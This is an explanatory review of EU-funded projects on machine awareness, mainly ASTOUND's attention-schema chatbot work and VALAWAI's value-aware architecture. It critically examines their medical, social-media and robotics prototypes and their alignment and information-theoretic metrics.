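The gains are large on artificial images and mostly small elsewhere. For the three image tasks, the table gives the best of three versions of the module, and on eye diseases the other two did worse than the plain network. The module helped against one method of altering images to fool the network, but against another it made the network consistently worse on one of the four datasets. Some of the improvement could come simply from the added parameters. For the language tasks, the researchers put the module only in the last layer of DistilBERT, a small older model, because inserting it throughout a trained network disrupts what the network has learned. They left tests on large language models, and so on anything like ASTOUND's chatbot, to future work.

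Better evidence for the theory comes from Graziano's own group. In *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024) trained some image-classifying networks with an attention schema, which predicts the network's own attention. They recorded the attention of one network, the sender, and scrambled half of the records. They then trained a second network, the receiver, to tell real records from scrambled ones. The receiver was right 52.8% of the time, barely better than guessing, when neither network had a schema, and 80.9% of the time when both did.

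Most of the benefit came from the sender's schema. A schema in the sender alone raised accuracy to 70.6%, while one in the receiver alone raised it only to 54.6%. Networks that learn to predict their own attention apparently become more regular, and so easier for other networks to read. Pairs of networks with schemas also did better at a game in which they coloured in a picture together and lost points for overlapping. The schema made no significant difference to image classification, even when the researchers retrained the networks on a second classification task. This suggests extra complexity does not explain the effect.

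This is a more promising basis for trust than the EIC's, because a machine that is easier to predict is easier to supervise. But the predictors here were other small networks, and people might not benefit in the same way. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge grants from AE Studios and the US National Institute of Mental Health, not from ASTOUND.

ASTOUND also compared chatbots with people. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers of several language models with those of 1,907 people on standard tests of theory of mind, the ability to track what other people think and feel. GPT-4, now an old model, matched or beat people on false beliefs, irony, hints and stories involving misdirection. It did badly only at recognising a faux pas, where it usually replied that it could not be sure what the speaker knew. When the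 researchers asked which explanation was more likely, it gave the right answer every time.

These results are awkward for ASTOUND's hypothesis because GPT-4 did this well without anyone adding an attention schema. A chatbot with one would have to beat a strong baseline, and ASTOUND does not seem to have published that comparison. CORDIS's *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness* lists nearly 50 publications, on subjects including museum chatbots, emotion in speech, sign language, smells and Parkinson's disease. Only one, *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), mentions the attention schema in its title. It thanks the ASTOUND team for discussions but names Canadian funders.

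The European Innovation Council's page on the project's outcome, *ASTOUND*, calls the work a breakthrough but gives no measurements. It describes two prototypes. DIALOGIC, from Indeep AI, helps people understand complex documents, and ASSIST-AI, from the Technical University of Madrid, is a conversational guide for museums. In January 2026 DIALOGIC won a further EIC grant to prepare it for the insurance industry. Both may well be good products, but that would not show that an attention schema improves conversation.

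### The race in generative AI

ASTOUND began on 1 December 2022, the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Within a year the team told the Commission that large language models had created a new paradigm and that it was turning to new problems, such as memorability and better alignment with moral values. On its page about the outcome, the EIC credits its own support with letting the project "pivot fast when LLMs reshaped the field". The rapid changes in AI put pressure on other projects too. In DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?*, Steels complains that new things happen in AI almost every week, and the article adds that proposals are often obsolete before the funding arrives.

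The European Innovation Council (EIC) has also changed its description of the portfolio. Its 2021 call did not mention generative AI, but the EIC now gives the portfolio's mission as strengthening Europe's position "in the race for future Generative AI". That fits ASTOUND after its pivot, but it is a poor description of METATOOL's tool-making robots, EMERGE's swarms or SymAware's drones, whose aims have little to do with generating text or images.

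Consciousness researchers have meanwhile started to examine commercial models directly. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) is a commentary on experiments that searched Anthropic's Claude for internal states the model can report. It counts error detection and knowing what one does not know among the relevant abilities, and links them to theories such as Graziano's. If models trained for other purposes already have some of these abilities, there is less reason to build them separately.

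Awareness Inside was a one-off call. The European Innovation Council's later challenges have more concrete goals. Its *EIC awards €118 million to 30 breakthrough research projects* (2026) lists generative AI agents for cancer care and robot collectives for construction sites among the 2025 subjects.

### The objection to building aware machines

In 2021, the year of the call, Metzinger argued for a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. His main concern is that a conscious machine might suffer. No accepted test would reveal this suffering, and because people can copy software easily, a single mistake could create it on an enormous scale. On this view, a public funder should not fund such research unless it can rule out that risk. The EU expert group had given a similar warning in its draft guidelines.

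A separate worry is that people may believe machines are conscious even if none ever is. Elamrani (2025), in *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*, cites surveys in which many people already believe that current AI may have some form of consciousness. A chatbot designed to seem aware would encourage this belief whether or not it was true, and the EIC treats this effect as an advantage in its argument about trust.

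Della Santina and colleagues ask in their introduction whether it is ethical to give machines awareness, but they do not answer the question. Elamrani, a co-author of that paper, comes closer to answering it. Elamrani distinguishes weak artificial consciousness, which imitates the functions of consciousness without any experience, from strong artificial consciousness, which would have real experience. Current systems are most likely not conscious in the human sense, in Elamrani's view, though some metaphysical views allow that they could be. Elamrani concludes that artificial consciousness appears "both indispensable and inevitable" for scientific progress, and that researchers should steer it responsibly.

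The distinction is a good defence for SymAware or METATOOL, since estimating a collision risk does not suggest that a drone feels anything. It works less well for ASTOUND. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that, according to Attention Schema Theory, a machine with a suitable schema that reported having a mind would not be lying, because it would be reporting the contents of an internal model, as people do. If the theory is right, full success for ASTOUND would have produced a machine that is conscious in the same sense as a person, and Metzinger's objection would apply directly. If the theory is wrong, the project was developing a possibly useful module under a misleading name. A codebook of attention patterns is much too simple to cause serious concern, but ASTOUND's stated goal was "to establish artificial consciousness in machines".

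A public funder can insist on ethical work alongside the engineering, which is a better argument for public funding than inevitability, since research that will happen anyway does not need the EIC's money. CAVAA is the clearest case, with an ethics framework meant to cover aware machines as well as their users. Its team at the Uehiro Oxford Institute set out to study what it means for an AI to be aware, whether AI systems can infringe people's privacy, and what alignment with human values would take. Much of the team's published work is about other subjects, such as software that predicts what treatment an incapacitated patient would want. But Register's 2025 paper *Individuating artificial moral patients* is about artificial beings that might deserve moral concern and how to tell where one ends and another begins.

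## VALAWAI: the design of a value-aware system

VALAWAI is the eighth Awareness Inside project. In *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, the official CORDIS report for October 2023 to March 2025, the partners argue that users often credit AI systems with an awareness of values that the systems lack, and that this can be dangerous. They consider the current practice of aligning systems with curated data insufficient, and want systems that can reflect on their own behaviour and justify it in moral terms.

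The VALAWAI section of the paper by Della Santina and colleagues states the project's thesis that "Value-awareness goes beyond value-alignment" and illustrates it with firefighting. Firefighters who are aware of their situation know the layout of the building, who is inside and what is burning. They use this knowledge to choose a course of action and can later explain the choice. Similarly, a value-aware system would represent values and norms, use them to decide or recommend, and cite them as reasons.

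Suppose two programs give identical advice about ventilation for every patient in a hospital's records. One has learned not to recommend it when certain phrases appear in the notes. The other represents autonomy as a value, checks each option against that value, and can report that it ruled out ventilation because the patient refused. The two are equally aligned in their behaviour, but only the second is value-aware. Doctors can inspect and correct the second more easily, and it may give better advice for a patient unlike any in the records.

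It is less clear that awareness is more than alignment. *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence* (Prevedello, Gravino and colleagues, 2025), a talk by the project's Sony team, ranks the concepts as "Alignment < awareness < consciousness", because awareness depends on a system's design and process as well as its output. Taken literally, this means that every aware system is aligned. That fits Osman's definition of awareness but not Steels's, under which the driver who knowingly goes through a red light is still aware. The safer reading is probably that awareness concerns how a system reaches its decisions, and that a system can have either property without the other.

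VALAWAI's *Value Awareness* divides the goal of building a value-aware system into four technical capabilities. The system must acquire the relevant value system from data or users, represent it in a form that allows reasoning, assess whether behaviour aligns with it, and explain behaviour in terms of it. Choosing the value system "remains a strictly human prerogative". This design is more modest than the moral consciousness promised in the original CORDIS grant summary.

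AI researchers have usually specified a value with only a label, such as "fairness". Osman instead describes a taxonomy that starts with an abstract value and branches into more concrete ones, ending in properties that a program can check. On a hospital ward, for example, autonomy might branch into informed consent, and informed consent into the properties that the patient was conscious and that someone explained the risks to her. The taxonomy also records how important each value is, so it can represent a full value system.

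### A workspace with a layer for reflection

The project took its architecture from a theory of consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed that the mind has a global workspace, through which many specialised processes share information. He drew on "blackboard systems", AI programs dating from the late 1960s in which separate modules read from and write to a common data structure. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux then suggested that the brain might implement this workspace using neurons with long fibres that connect distant regions, and called their version the Global Neuronal Workspace. VALAWAI adds a layer for reflection and calls the result the Reflective Global Neuronal Workspace.

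VALAWAI's *Neural Models* sets out three layers. The bottom layer, C0, consists of specialised processes that run in parallel without access to each other's inner workings. One might recognise faces while another detects emotion in a voice. Their outputs compete for the workspace, C1, which admits only the winner. In the brain, some workspace neurons suddenly become active together and suppress the rest, which the theory calls "ignition". The workspace then broadcasts the winning content to the specialised processes, so they all work from the same account of the situation. The added layer, C2, monitors C1, deliberates about what happens there, and feeds its conclusions back.

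For the patient who refuses a ventilator, C0 processes would read her notes and her oxygen level. C1 would combine these to identify respiratory failure and propose ventilation. C2 would detect that the proposal conflicts with autonomy and report the conflict to C1, which would then choose an oxygen mask.

VALAWAI compares C0 and C1 to fast, intuitive thinking and C2 to slow deliberation, and cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt for the view that moral judgement involves both. Citing Haidt is risky because he is best known for arguing that people mostly use moral reasoning to defend judgements they have already made intuitively. A reflective layer that worked this way would produce fluent justifications without changing any decisions, so the feedback from C2 to C1 is essential to the design.

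In the software version, which VALAWAI describes in its architecture documentation, norms govern the C1 components and values govern the C2 components. This fits Sileno and Zurek's scheme of norms as constraints and values as objectives. Only C0 components, which include sensors and actuators, interact directly with the outside world. Data can flow between any of the layers, but control runs only downwards. A C2 component can change the settings of the components below it or rewire the connections between them. For example, it could disconnect a C1 component from one hate-speech detector and connect it to another that takes users' feedback into account. It can also send C1 components feedback about values and leave the decision to them.

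People select C2's values by hand while the system is offline, and nothing inside the system controls C2. This prevents the software from drifting towards priorities that nobody chose, but it also means that someone has to notice and update the settings if a patient changes her mind about what matters most to her. The project may later let users influence the values directly.

### One treatment plan in the software

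VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment Planner Demonstration* is a simplified version of the hospital application. A doctor opens the interface, a C0 component, and enters a patient and her current condition. The doctor then selects the treatment actions and enters the condition expected afterwards.

The interface sends this plan to a C1 component, which checks whether the actions follow the hospital's NIT protocol, a scale for how intensively to treat a patient. It also sends the plan to four C2 components, each of which calculates how well the plan aligns with one of the four values of medical ethics. After a few seconds the doctor can reload the page to see the results. A plan to ventilate the patient who refused might score high on beneficence but low on autonomy. The doctor can then change the plan or keep it.

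A program called the Master of VALAWAI carries all messages between components. According to VALAWAI, each component registers with the Master when it starts, giving its name, version and a technical description of the messages it sends and accepts. The Master connects two components if their message formats match. It can also copy the traffic on a connection to a C2 component, which could allow the reflective layer to monitor the other layers. The components can run on different computers, but the project acknowledges that the Master is a single point of failure.

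This is sensible engineering, but it differs from the theory in two important ways. The Master forwards messages according to their format, so processes do not compete, and no winner is broadcast to all of them. A doctor needs both the protocol check and the autonomy score, so a hospital would hardly want them to compete. But without the competition, the design looks much like an ordinary messaging system, and the neuroscience explains little about how it works.

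The other difference concerns reflection. In the demonstration, the four C2 evaluators connect to the doctor's interface, not to the protocol checker. They evaluate the same plan as the protocol checker but do not monitor its reasoning or send it feedback. The architecture allows for this feedback, but in the demonstration only the doctor considers the protocol and the values together.

The doctor also sets the priorities among the four values, since no component in the demonstration ranks them or combines their scores. The software therefore has a set of values but not a value system, which is probably right for a tool meant to advise doctors. The doctor's forecast may also affect the scores. Osman describes the hospital work as judging actions by their potential outcomes, so an optimistic doctor could get a better score than a pessimistic one for the same treatment.

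Justification is the least developed part of the thesis. A doctor who sees a low score for autonomy learns that something is wrong, but not why. VALAWAI's *C2* lists nine reflective components, none dedicated to explanation. The closest uses a large language model to comment on a conversation in light of a list of values. This is in tension with Steels's remark to DeepSync that generative AI is "a prediction machine" with no grasp of what its output is about. Osman concedes that research on value-based explanation is underdeveloped, and hopes to build it on the symbolic representation of values.

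### Judging an act by whether it can be justified to others

The project has also developed a theory of how an AI system should make moral judgements. It draws on contractualism, which Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) define in *The Cognitive Mechanisms of Contractualist Moral Decision-Making* as the theory that an act is permissible if everyone relevantly affected could reasonably agree to it. This philosophical theory inspired their psychological theory of how people think, and VALAWAI's researchers apply it to machines.

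*Moral agents as relational systems* (Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues, 2024) presents a contract-based model as an alternative to utilitarian algorithms, which maximise benefit and minimise harm. Vidal, Marchesi and colleagues object that such algorithms ignore how an act distributes benefits and burdens, as long as the majority gains. In their model, the AI system has obligations to people under a kind of social contract. To judge an act, it works out which norms the act would break and estimates how much each norm matters to each person affected. It then learns from people's feedback, and can add new norms or adjust how much a norm matters in a particular social group or type of relationship.

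Suppose someone tells a cleaning robot to vacuum at eleven at night while a flatmate is asleep. The norm of doing what the user asks then conflicts with the norm against waking people. If the flatmate has an early shift and the user only mildly prefers a clean floor, the robot can justify the delay to both of them. In a household where everyone works nights, the robot should learn that the norm about noise matters much less at that hour.

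In *Modelling Moral Decision-Making in a Contractualist Artificial Agent*, Dalmasso, Marcos-Vidal and Pretus (2025) built Sweepy, a simulated cleaning robot of this kind. It combines predefined norms with user feedback, and in simulations it learned to adapt its actions to different scenarios. They argue that this approach supports autonomy and fairness better than either utilitarian or purely rule-based models. Simulations can show that the learning works, but not that real people would find the robot's decisions justified, because the programmers decide what the simulated users want.

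A deeper problem with learning from feedback is that it records what people do accept, while contractualism asks what they could *reasonably* accept. The robot would learn to give the most weight to the norms of a domineering flatmate who complains about everything, and hardly any to those of a shy one who never complains. Dalmasso and colleagues describe Sweepy as making users more satisfied by aligning its behaviour with their individual preferences. That is useful in a cleaning robot, but it is closer to personalisation than to justification. The model would need an independent standard for which complaints are reasonable, which is the hardest part of contractualism.

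A designer also has to decide how to combine the estimates for different people. If the robot adds them up, many mild complaints can outweigh one serious complaint, a fault that Vidal and colleagues also find in utilitarian algorithms. Contractualist philosophers usually avoid this by comparing individual complaints one at a time, so that the strongest objection is considered however many people are on the other side.

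### Measuring whether components use each other's information

According to VALAWAI's *Acknowledgements*, Sony Europe was responsible for defining the project's quantitative measures. CORDIS lists five. Two use conditional mutual information, one to assess how well components are integrated and the other how much each contributes to awareness. A third scores how well a set of norms aligns with values. A fourth uses large language models to assess values in social robots, and the fifth uses experiments to find out whether users perceive a system as value-aware.

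Conditional mutual information comes from information theory. For three variables *X*, *Y* and *Z*, its definition is

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z} p(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y\mid z)}{p(x\mid z)\,p(y\mid z)}$$

where *p* stands for probability. It measures, in bits, how much *X* reveals about *Y* to someone who already knows *Z*. It is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent given *Z*, and in that case *X* adds nothing.

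Neuroscientists have to infer how brain regions influence each other from recordings of their activity. In software, the connections are known from the start, but some may carry signals that make no difference to the receiving component. Prevedello and colleagues test for this with conditional mutual information. For a component with inputs *X* and *Z* and output *Y*, a value of *I*(*X*;*Y*|*Z*) above zero means that *Y* depends on *X* in a way that *Z* does not already account for. Repeating the test for every connection produces a map of the ones that matter, which they call functional connectivity. They also propose tracing which components switch on in response to a particular input, though this only works in systems whose components turn on and off.

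Let *X* be whether a patient consents to ventilation and *Z* whether she medically needs it, where each is independently yes in half of all cases. A program recommends ventilation only if both answers are yes. When there is no need, the program never recommends it, so consent gives no information about the output. When there is a need, consent determines the output and so gives one bit of information about it. The average is 0.5 bits. A program that ignored consent would score zero, so the measure can detect a consent check that has no effect on the recommendation.

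If the program instead ventilates only the patients who need it and refuse, the score is still 0.5 bits. If the program ignores consent and ventilates the patients who need it and have an even bed number, as half of them do, consent scores zero, but the score is again 0.5 bits when *X* is whether the bed number is even. Conditional mutual information detects that one variable influences another, but it cannot show whether the program respects or violates a value, or whether the variable represents a value at all.

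A low score can mislead too. If every patient in the test data consents, consent never varies, so the score is zero even for a program that would respect a refusal. The score is also zero if *Z* already contains the same information as *X*. This would be common on a ward, where the same refusal may appear in several records.

### Scoring a norm by the changes it produces

The project's alignment measure goes back to *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), which predates VALAWAI. The paper uses the model of states and transitions described earlier, in which a 20% income tax, for example, changes the state that receiving a salary leads to. It defines a value as a preference between states. A function, Prf, assigns each change of state a number between −1 and 1, which is positive if the new state is better by that value and negative if it is worse.

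The alignment of a norm *n* with a value *v* is the average preference over all the transitions in the world where the norm applies:

$$\text{Algn}_{n,v}=\frac{\sum_{p}\sum_{d=1}^{\text{length}(p)}\text{Prf}_v\big(p_I[d],\,p_F[d]\big)}{\sum_{p}\text{length}(p)}$$

Here *p* is a path, or sequence of transitions, and *p<sub>I</sub>*[*d*] and *p<sub>F</sub>*[*d*] are the states before and after its step *d*. Suppose a consent rule produces a single path of three steps, which change the patient's situation with respect to autonomy by 0.2, 0.1 and −0.1. The alignment is the average of these changes, about 0.07. In larger worlds, a computer samples paths at random instead of following them all.

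A positive score does not show that the norm helped. If autonomy on the ward would have improved by an average of 0.10 per step without the rule, the rule made things worse. Sierra and colleagues therefore also define relative alignment, the difference between two norms' scores, which here is about −0.03.

They tested the method on a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 points if they cooperate and 3 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 9 and the other gets nothing. The norms were three tax rules: no tax, a flat tax of one third, and a graduated tax that takes nothing from gains of 3, 3 points from gains of 6 and 5 points from gains of 9. The value was equality, which the researchers defined in four ways. They ran 20,000 samples of ten rounds for each combination. These are the rankings from the point of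 view of a player who always cooperates, against an opponent who chooses at random:

| What the player prefers in the name of equality | Ranking of the tax rules |
| --- | --- |
| A smaller relative gap between the players | Graduated tax first, the other two tied |
| A smaller gap, if own gain does not fall | All three tied |
| Higher own gain, if equality does not fall | All three tied |
| Higher own gain, regardless of equality | No tax, then flat tax, then graduated tax |

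The graduated tax is at opposite ends in the first and last rows. The last definition is also just self-interest under the name of equality. Sierra and colleagues included it to show that people interpret values differently, which is fair, but it also shows that the formula cannot reject a definition unrelated to the value.

Under the first definition, the preference is the difference between two states' scores, so averaging over a path cancels out the intermediate steps and only its beginning and end count. Applied to patients' comfort, such a score would treat a week of severe pain followed by recovery the same as a comfortable week with the same outcome. Sierra and colleagues suggest that later versions could take account of such fluctuations. They also treat all transitions as equally likely, which they admit is unrealistic. On a ward, this would give a one-in-a-thousand complication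 the same weight as an ordinary recovery.

The formula also fits poorly with the contract-based model. Sierra and colleagues treat values in explicitly consequentialist terms and suggest a plain average as one way to combine several people's preferences. Suppose a new rule improves matters by 0.3 for nine patients and makes them worse by 1, the largest possible loss, for a tenth. The average is still positive, at 0.17. A contractualist would ask how the hospital could justify the rule to the tenth patient, and Vidal and colleagues proposed their model because utilitarian algorithms leave that question out. VALAWAI therefore has two moral theories that can lead to different judgements of the same rule, and it would need to decide which one takes precedence.

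Two further tools in the C2 layer build on the alignment score. One uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to work out how much each norm in a set contributes. Suppose a consent rule scores 0.1 on its own, a rule on family visits scores 0 on its own, and the two together score 0.3. Adding the consent rule first raises the score by 0.1, and adding it second raises the score by 0.3, so its share is the average, 0.2. The visiting rule gets the remaining 0.1. This could help a hospital find rules that contribute nothing to the alignment score.

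The other tool measures whether several values are compatible under the same norms. According to VALAWAI's *Value compatibility calculator*, it reports the highest of the values' alignment scores. A protocol that scored 0.8 on autonomy and −0.9 on justice would then get a compatibility of 0.8, which makes no sense because the protocol is badly aligned with justice. The lowest score would be the natural choice, so this may well be a mistake in the documentation.

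### What a high score would show

A system could do well on both kinds of measure without being aware of values in any interesting sense. High conditional mutual information would show that its components use each other's information. A high alignment score would show that its norms lead to states that score well on a chosen function. Neither measure can be used to tell whether that function is a poor account of autonomy.

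One advantage of the scoring function is that people can read it. A doctor who thinks a formula for autonomy gives too little weight to a patient's earlier wishes can point to the missing term and ask for a change. This is much harder with a neural network that has learned its values from training data. That is a good argument for explicit values, whether or not we call the system aware.

Prevedello and colleagues define awareness by three properties: access to information, a coherent internal representation, and the ability to express that representation. Awareness in this sense is more than information flow. Conditional mutual information addresses only the first property. The other two are closer to what most people would mean by understanding a value, and they are harder to measure. The definition was still tentative in February 2025, when the team ended its talk by asking the audience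 for opinions.

The experiments on users' perceptions measure how value-aware a system seems to users. A high rating cannot count as evidence that the system is value-aware, because the project's own starting point is that people too readily see value-awareness in systems that lack it. The ratings would be more useful as a warning if researchers compared them with what the system can do. Using a language model as the judge has a similar weakness, because someone then has to establish that the model understands the values.

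A better test would be to intervene. Researchers could raise the priority of autonomy and check that the recommendations change in cases where autonomy is at stake and stay the same elsewhere. They could also remove the value that the system's explanation names and see whether the decision changes. Removing the awareness component is a useful test for any Awareness Inside project, but it is less simple in the treatment planner. The C2 scores go only to the doctor, so switching off the C2 layer would not change the protocol check. The experiment would have to compare doctors' decisions with and without the scores.

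## VALAWAI: trials in hospitals, social media and robots

According to VALAWAI, the Spanish National Research Council and Hospital del Mar's research institute worked on medical protocols, Sony Europe on social media, and Ghent University and the Italian Institute of Technology on social robots. Each group has built prototypes, but none has described one in everyday use. Two and a half years into the four-year project, the partners were still starting to collect data, holding focus groups and setting up experiments, according to CORDIS. The European Innovation Council lists real-world validation among the next steps.

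| Domain | Prototypes | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | Treatment planner for simulated patients | Discussions with three doctors; design of a study with ten clinicians |
| Social media | Classifier for moral language; component that rates posts for a user | Analysis of 175,938 posts from 516 accounts |
| Robots | Dialogue system with a camera | Six conversations; studies of how people perceive robots |

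### Medicine: cases from one hospital

Hospital del Mar has more than 1,600 care protocols. In *Towards Value Awareness in the Medical Field*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues chose the NIT protocol as a good place to look for ethical conflicts. A hospital working group had adapted it in 2019–2020 from a protocol at an American veterans' hospital. Clinicians and the patient, or her representative, agree on one of five levels of treatment. Level 1 allows everything that might prolong life, level 3 allows tests and non-invasive treatment but no intensive care, and level 5 allows only comfort care for a dying patient. The patient who refuses a ventilator might be at level 3, which still allows an oxygen mask.

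Much of the information the researchers needed existed only on paper or in doctors' heads, so they started collecting cases. Each entry describes the patient's condition, which of eleven types of action the doctors took, and what changed as a result. Doctors also judge whether each action promoted, demoted or did not affect each of seven values: the four principles of medical ethics, plus cost efficiency, pain control and quality of life.

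In Case 4, a 73-year-old with less than six months to live entered the hospital at level 4, which covers symptom control and palliative care. A doctor had a catheter inserted into the patient's abdomen to improve comfort. The procedure did not fit level 4, and the researchers note that the patient should have been at level 3. The doctors compiling the case judged that the catheter promoted autonomy, beneficence, pain control and quality of life, but demoted non-maleficence, justice and cost efficiency.

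This example shows why a hospital might want more than a protocol check, which would only have reported a violation. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues want to help staff decide when to break a protocol. The demonstration software is stricter. VALAWAI's *Patient Treatment UI*, which documents the doctor's screen, warns that an action in breach of the protocol "must not be performed under any circumstances". It also states that the software uses simulated patients and is not intended for clinical use.

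### Formulas for the four principles

Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, in *User Study Design for Identifying the Semantics of Bioethical Principles*, describe several months of discussions with three of the hospital's doctors about how to compute the principles. They treat beneficence and non-maleficence as values that depend on consequences, and score an action by comparing the patient before and after it:

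$$f_V(C,C') = G_V\Big(\sum_i g_V^i(c_i,c_i')\Big)$$

Here *C* and *C′* are the patient's condition before and after the action, described by criteria such as frailty, expected survival and discomfort. The function *g* compares the two readings of one criterion, and *G* turns the total of these comparisons into a score. The simplest version uses scales where lower is better, subtracts each new reading from the old one and adds up the differences. If a patient's discomfort falls from 3 to 1 and her frailty rises from 2 to 3, the score is 2 − 1 = 1.

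The discussions produced a list of 13 criteria but did not settle *g* and *G*. The formula also leaves out the action itself because, according to the researchers, it evaluates only outcomes. Case 4 suggests this is a mistake. The catheter made the patient more comfortable, yet the doctors judged that it demoted non-maleficence, probably because inserting a catheter is itself harmful or risky. A comparison of before and after would miss this unless one of the criteria recorded it.

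Autonomy and justice are duties in this scheme, so their scores depend on whether staff followed certain moral norms. The doctors identified three norms for autonomy. Staff must tell the patient what accepting or declining a treatment would mean, unless she prefers not to know. They must also respect her wishes and not pressure her.

The planned questionnaire represents these norms with three yes-or-no variables: whether the patient understood the instructions, whether someone informed her about each treatment, and whether she decided without pressure. None records whether staff followed her decision. If a doctor explains everything, applies no pressure, and then ventilates her against her refusal, all three variables are "yes", so any formula built from them gives the same autonomy score as if the doctor had respected her decision. This looks like an oversight, since following the patient's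 decision is on the researchers' own list of norms, but it affects the kind of case the tool is for.

Adding the missing variable would not fully solve the problem. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues suggest a weighted sum of the norms, and with equal weights a doctor who broke only the norm on wishes would score 0.67 out of 1. Yet under their definition of a duty, disregarding a patient's directives is unacceptable whatever else the doctor does. Multiplying the variables would fit that definition better, because a single violation would make the score zero.

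The researchers have not found a formula for justice. They explain that it cannot be computed for one patient alone because it requires comparing her treatment with that of similar patients. VALAWAI nevertheless lists a software component that calculates a justice score for a treatment applied to a patient. Doctors would be wise to ignore that score until the researchers have a definition of justice.

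### A study design with ten clinicians

Three doctors are too few to represent their profession, so Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues designed a questionnaire that other hospitals could repeat. They published the design without results.

Five professionals each review 15 of 75 real cases and pick out those where values might conflict. The researchers then vary the relevant details to produce about 150 realistic synthetic cases. Ten doctors and nurses from Hospital del Mar each see 15 of these, with the diagnosis, and predict how a given action would change the patient's condition. Each then sees 45 other cases, with the outcome but not the diagnosis, and judges whether the action promoted, demoted or did not affect each principle. For each principle, this gives three judgements per case and 450 in total.

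A computer then searches for the formula that best reproduces these judgements. It builds candidates from the patient variables, whole numbers and the four arithmetic operations, and penalises long formulas. The printed list of inputs also includes the clinician's own judgement, which is surely a mistake, since the winning formula could then simply repeat it. A more serious limitation is the lack of "maximum" and "minimum" operations, which the researchers leave to future work. Beneficence is about gains and non-maleficence about losses, and a formula needs something like a maximum to count only the gains. Without one, the search has to approximate it with a longer formula, which the penalty discourages.

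The researchers and their medical partners also expect the diagnosis to be irrelevant to the principles once the other variables are known. Their design cannot test this properly, because the clinicians who judge the principles do not see the diagnosis. Showing it to half of them would be an easy improvement.

Even a successful study would only describe how ten people at one hospital label written cases. Clinicians may decide differently when treating patients. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) cites evidence that physicians' stated priorities diverge from their clinical decisions. It uses the decisions of physicians and language models to measure how they weigh the same four principles, and finds that both have distinct priorities. VALAWAI's questionnaire would be more convincing with a similar check against real decisions.

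### From one action to a whole protocol

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use an action's score for a value, which lies between −1 and 1, to score norms about that action. If the action promotes the value, a norm that permits the action gets a positive score, a norm that requires it gets at least as high a score, and a norm that forbids it gets a negative score. If the action demotes the value, the signs are reversed. For example, ventilating a patient who has refused demotes autonomy, so a norm that forbids it gets a positive score for autonomy.

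A protocol is a set of norms, and its score combines theirs. The researchers have not decided how to combine them. A simple average could hide a bad norm that a hospital would want to know about. If a protocol has 19 norms that score 0.1 on autonomy and one that scores −0.9, the average is still positive, at 0.05.

*Towards Automating the Design of Value-Aligned Clinical Protocols* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that writes protocols. It first learns from clinicians' labels how well each action is likely to align with each principle. Then, for each type of patient, it discards any action if another aligns at least as well with every principle and better with at least one. The remaining actions form the Pareto front.

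Suppose ventilation scores 0.8 on beneficence and −0.9 on autonomy, an oxygen mask scores 0.4 and 0.7, and waiting scores 0.1 and 0.7. If all three options score the same on the other principles, the algorithm drops waiting, because the mask is better for the patient and respects her wishes equally well. It keeps the mask and ventilation, and the user chooses between them. The chosen action then becomes obligatory for every patient in the same state.

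The resulting protocol is not necessarily aligned with all four values, although Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues state that it is by construction. Ventilation stays on the front because no other option scores higher on beneficence, and a user who chose it would create a duty to ventilate people against their will. The algorithm usefully removes options that nobody should want, but it does not resolve the conflict between those that remain. The researchers report no data and leave a test on Hospital del Mar's protocols to future work.

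### Social media: moral language in the Italian immigration debate

The social media work has by far the most data. In *Fine-Grained Clustering of Social Media*, Brugnoli, Gravino and colleagues studied 175,938 posts about immigration, published on Twitter (now X) from 2018 to 2022 by 479 Italian news outlets and 37 political accounts. Other users shared these posts about 1.7 million times. The political accounts wrote 13% of the posts but received 58% of the shares.

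The researchers detected values using Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and purity and degradation. They trained a language model to assign each post to one of the pairs or to none. According to VALAWAI's *MFT Values Detection*, the model was trained on 1,724 labelled posts and works only for Italian posts about immigration.

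The model treats each pair as one label, so a post pitying migrants who drown and a post accusing migrants of harming Italians could both count as "care and harm". The label shows which moral concern a post appeals to, but not which side its author takes.

Brugnoli and colleagues then grouped the accounts by their audiences. They built a matrix *A* that records how often each user shared each account's posts, and computed *A*<sup>T</sup>*A*, which links accounts whose posts were shared by the same people. A user who shared one account's posts four times and another's five times adds 20 to the link between the two accounts. They then used a standard clustering algorithm to find groups of closely linked accounts.

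With all posts included, the result looked like a two-party system plus some unaligned news outlets. With only moral posts, the algorithm separated the far left from the left and the populist Five Star Movement from the right, which the researchers consider closer to real Italian politics. Accounts and users on the right rarely stood out for language about care and harm, while those in the centre and on the left rarely stood out for language about loyalty or authority. These profiles are relative to the network average, so they do not show that people on the right care little about harm.

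It is less certain that the moral content of the posts produced the finer groups. Removing posts also makes the network sparser, which could by itself break large groups into smaller ones. The researchers compared their result with 10,000 random reshufflings of the accounts, but this tests only whether the two sets of groups overlap more than chance would predict. Repeating the analysis on a random sample of posts, equal in number to the moral ones, would be easy and would show whether moral content made the difference.

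CORDIS reports that the finding will make it possible to recommend opposing views close to a user's moral profile. For example, a left-wing user who mostly shares posts about care might see a right-wing post arguing that stricter borders would prevent deaths at sea, instead of one about loyalty to the nation. The user might find an argument about care easier to take seriously.

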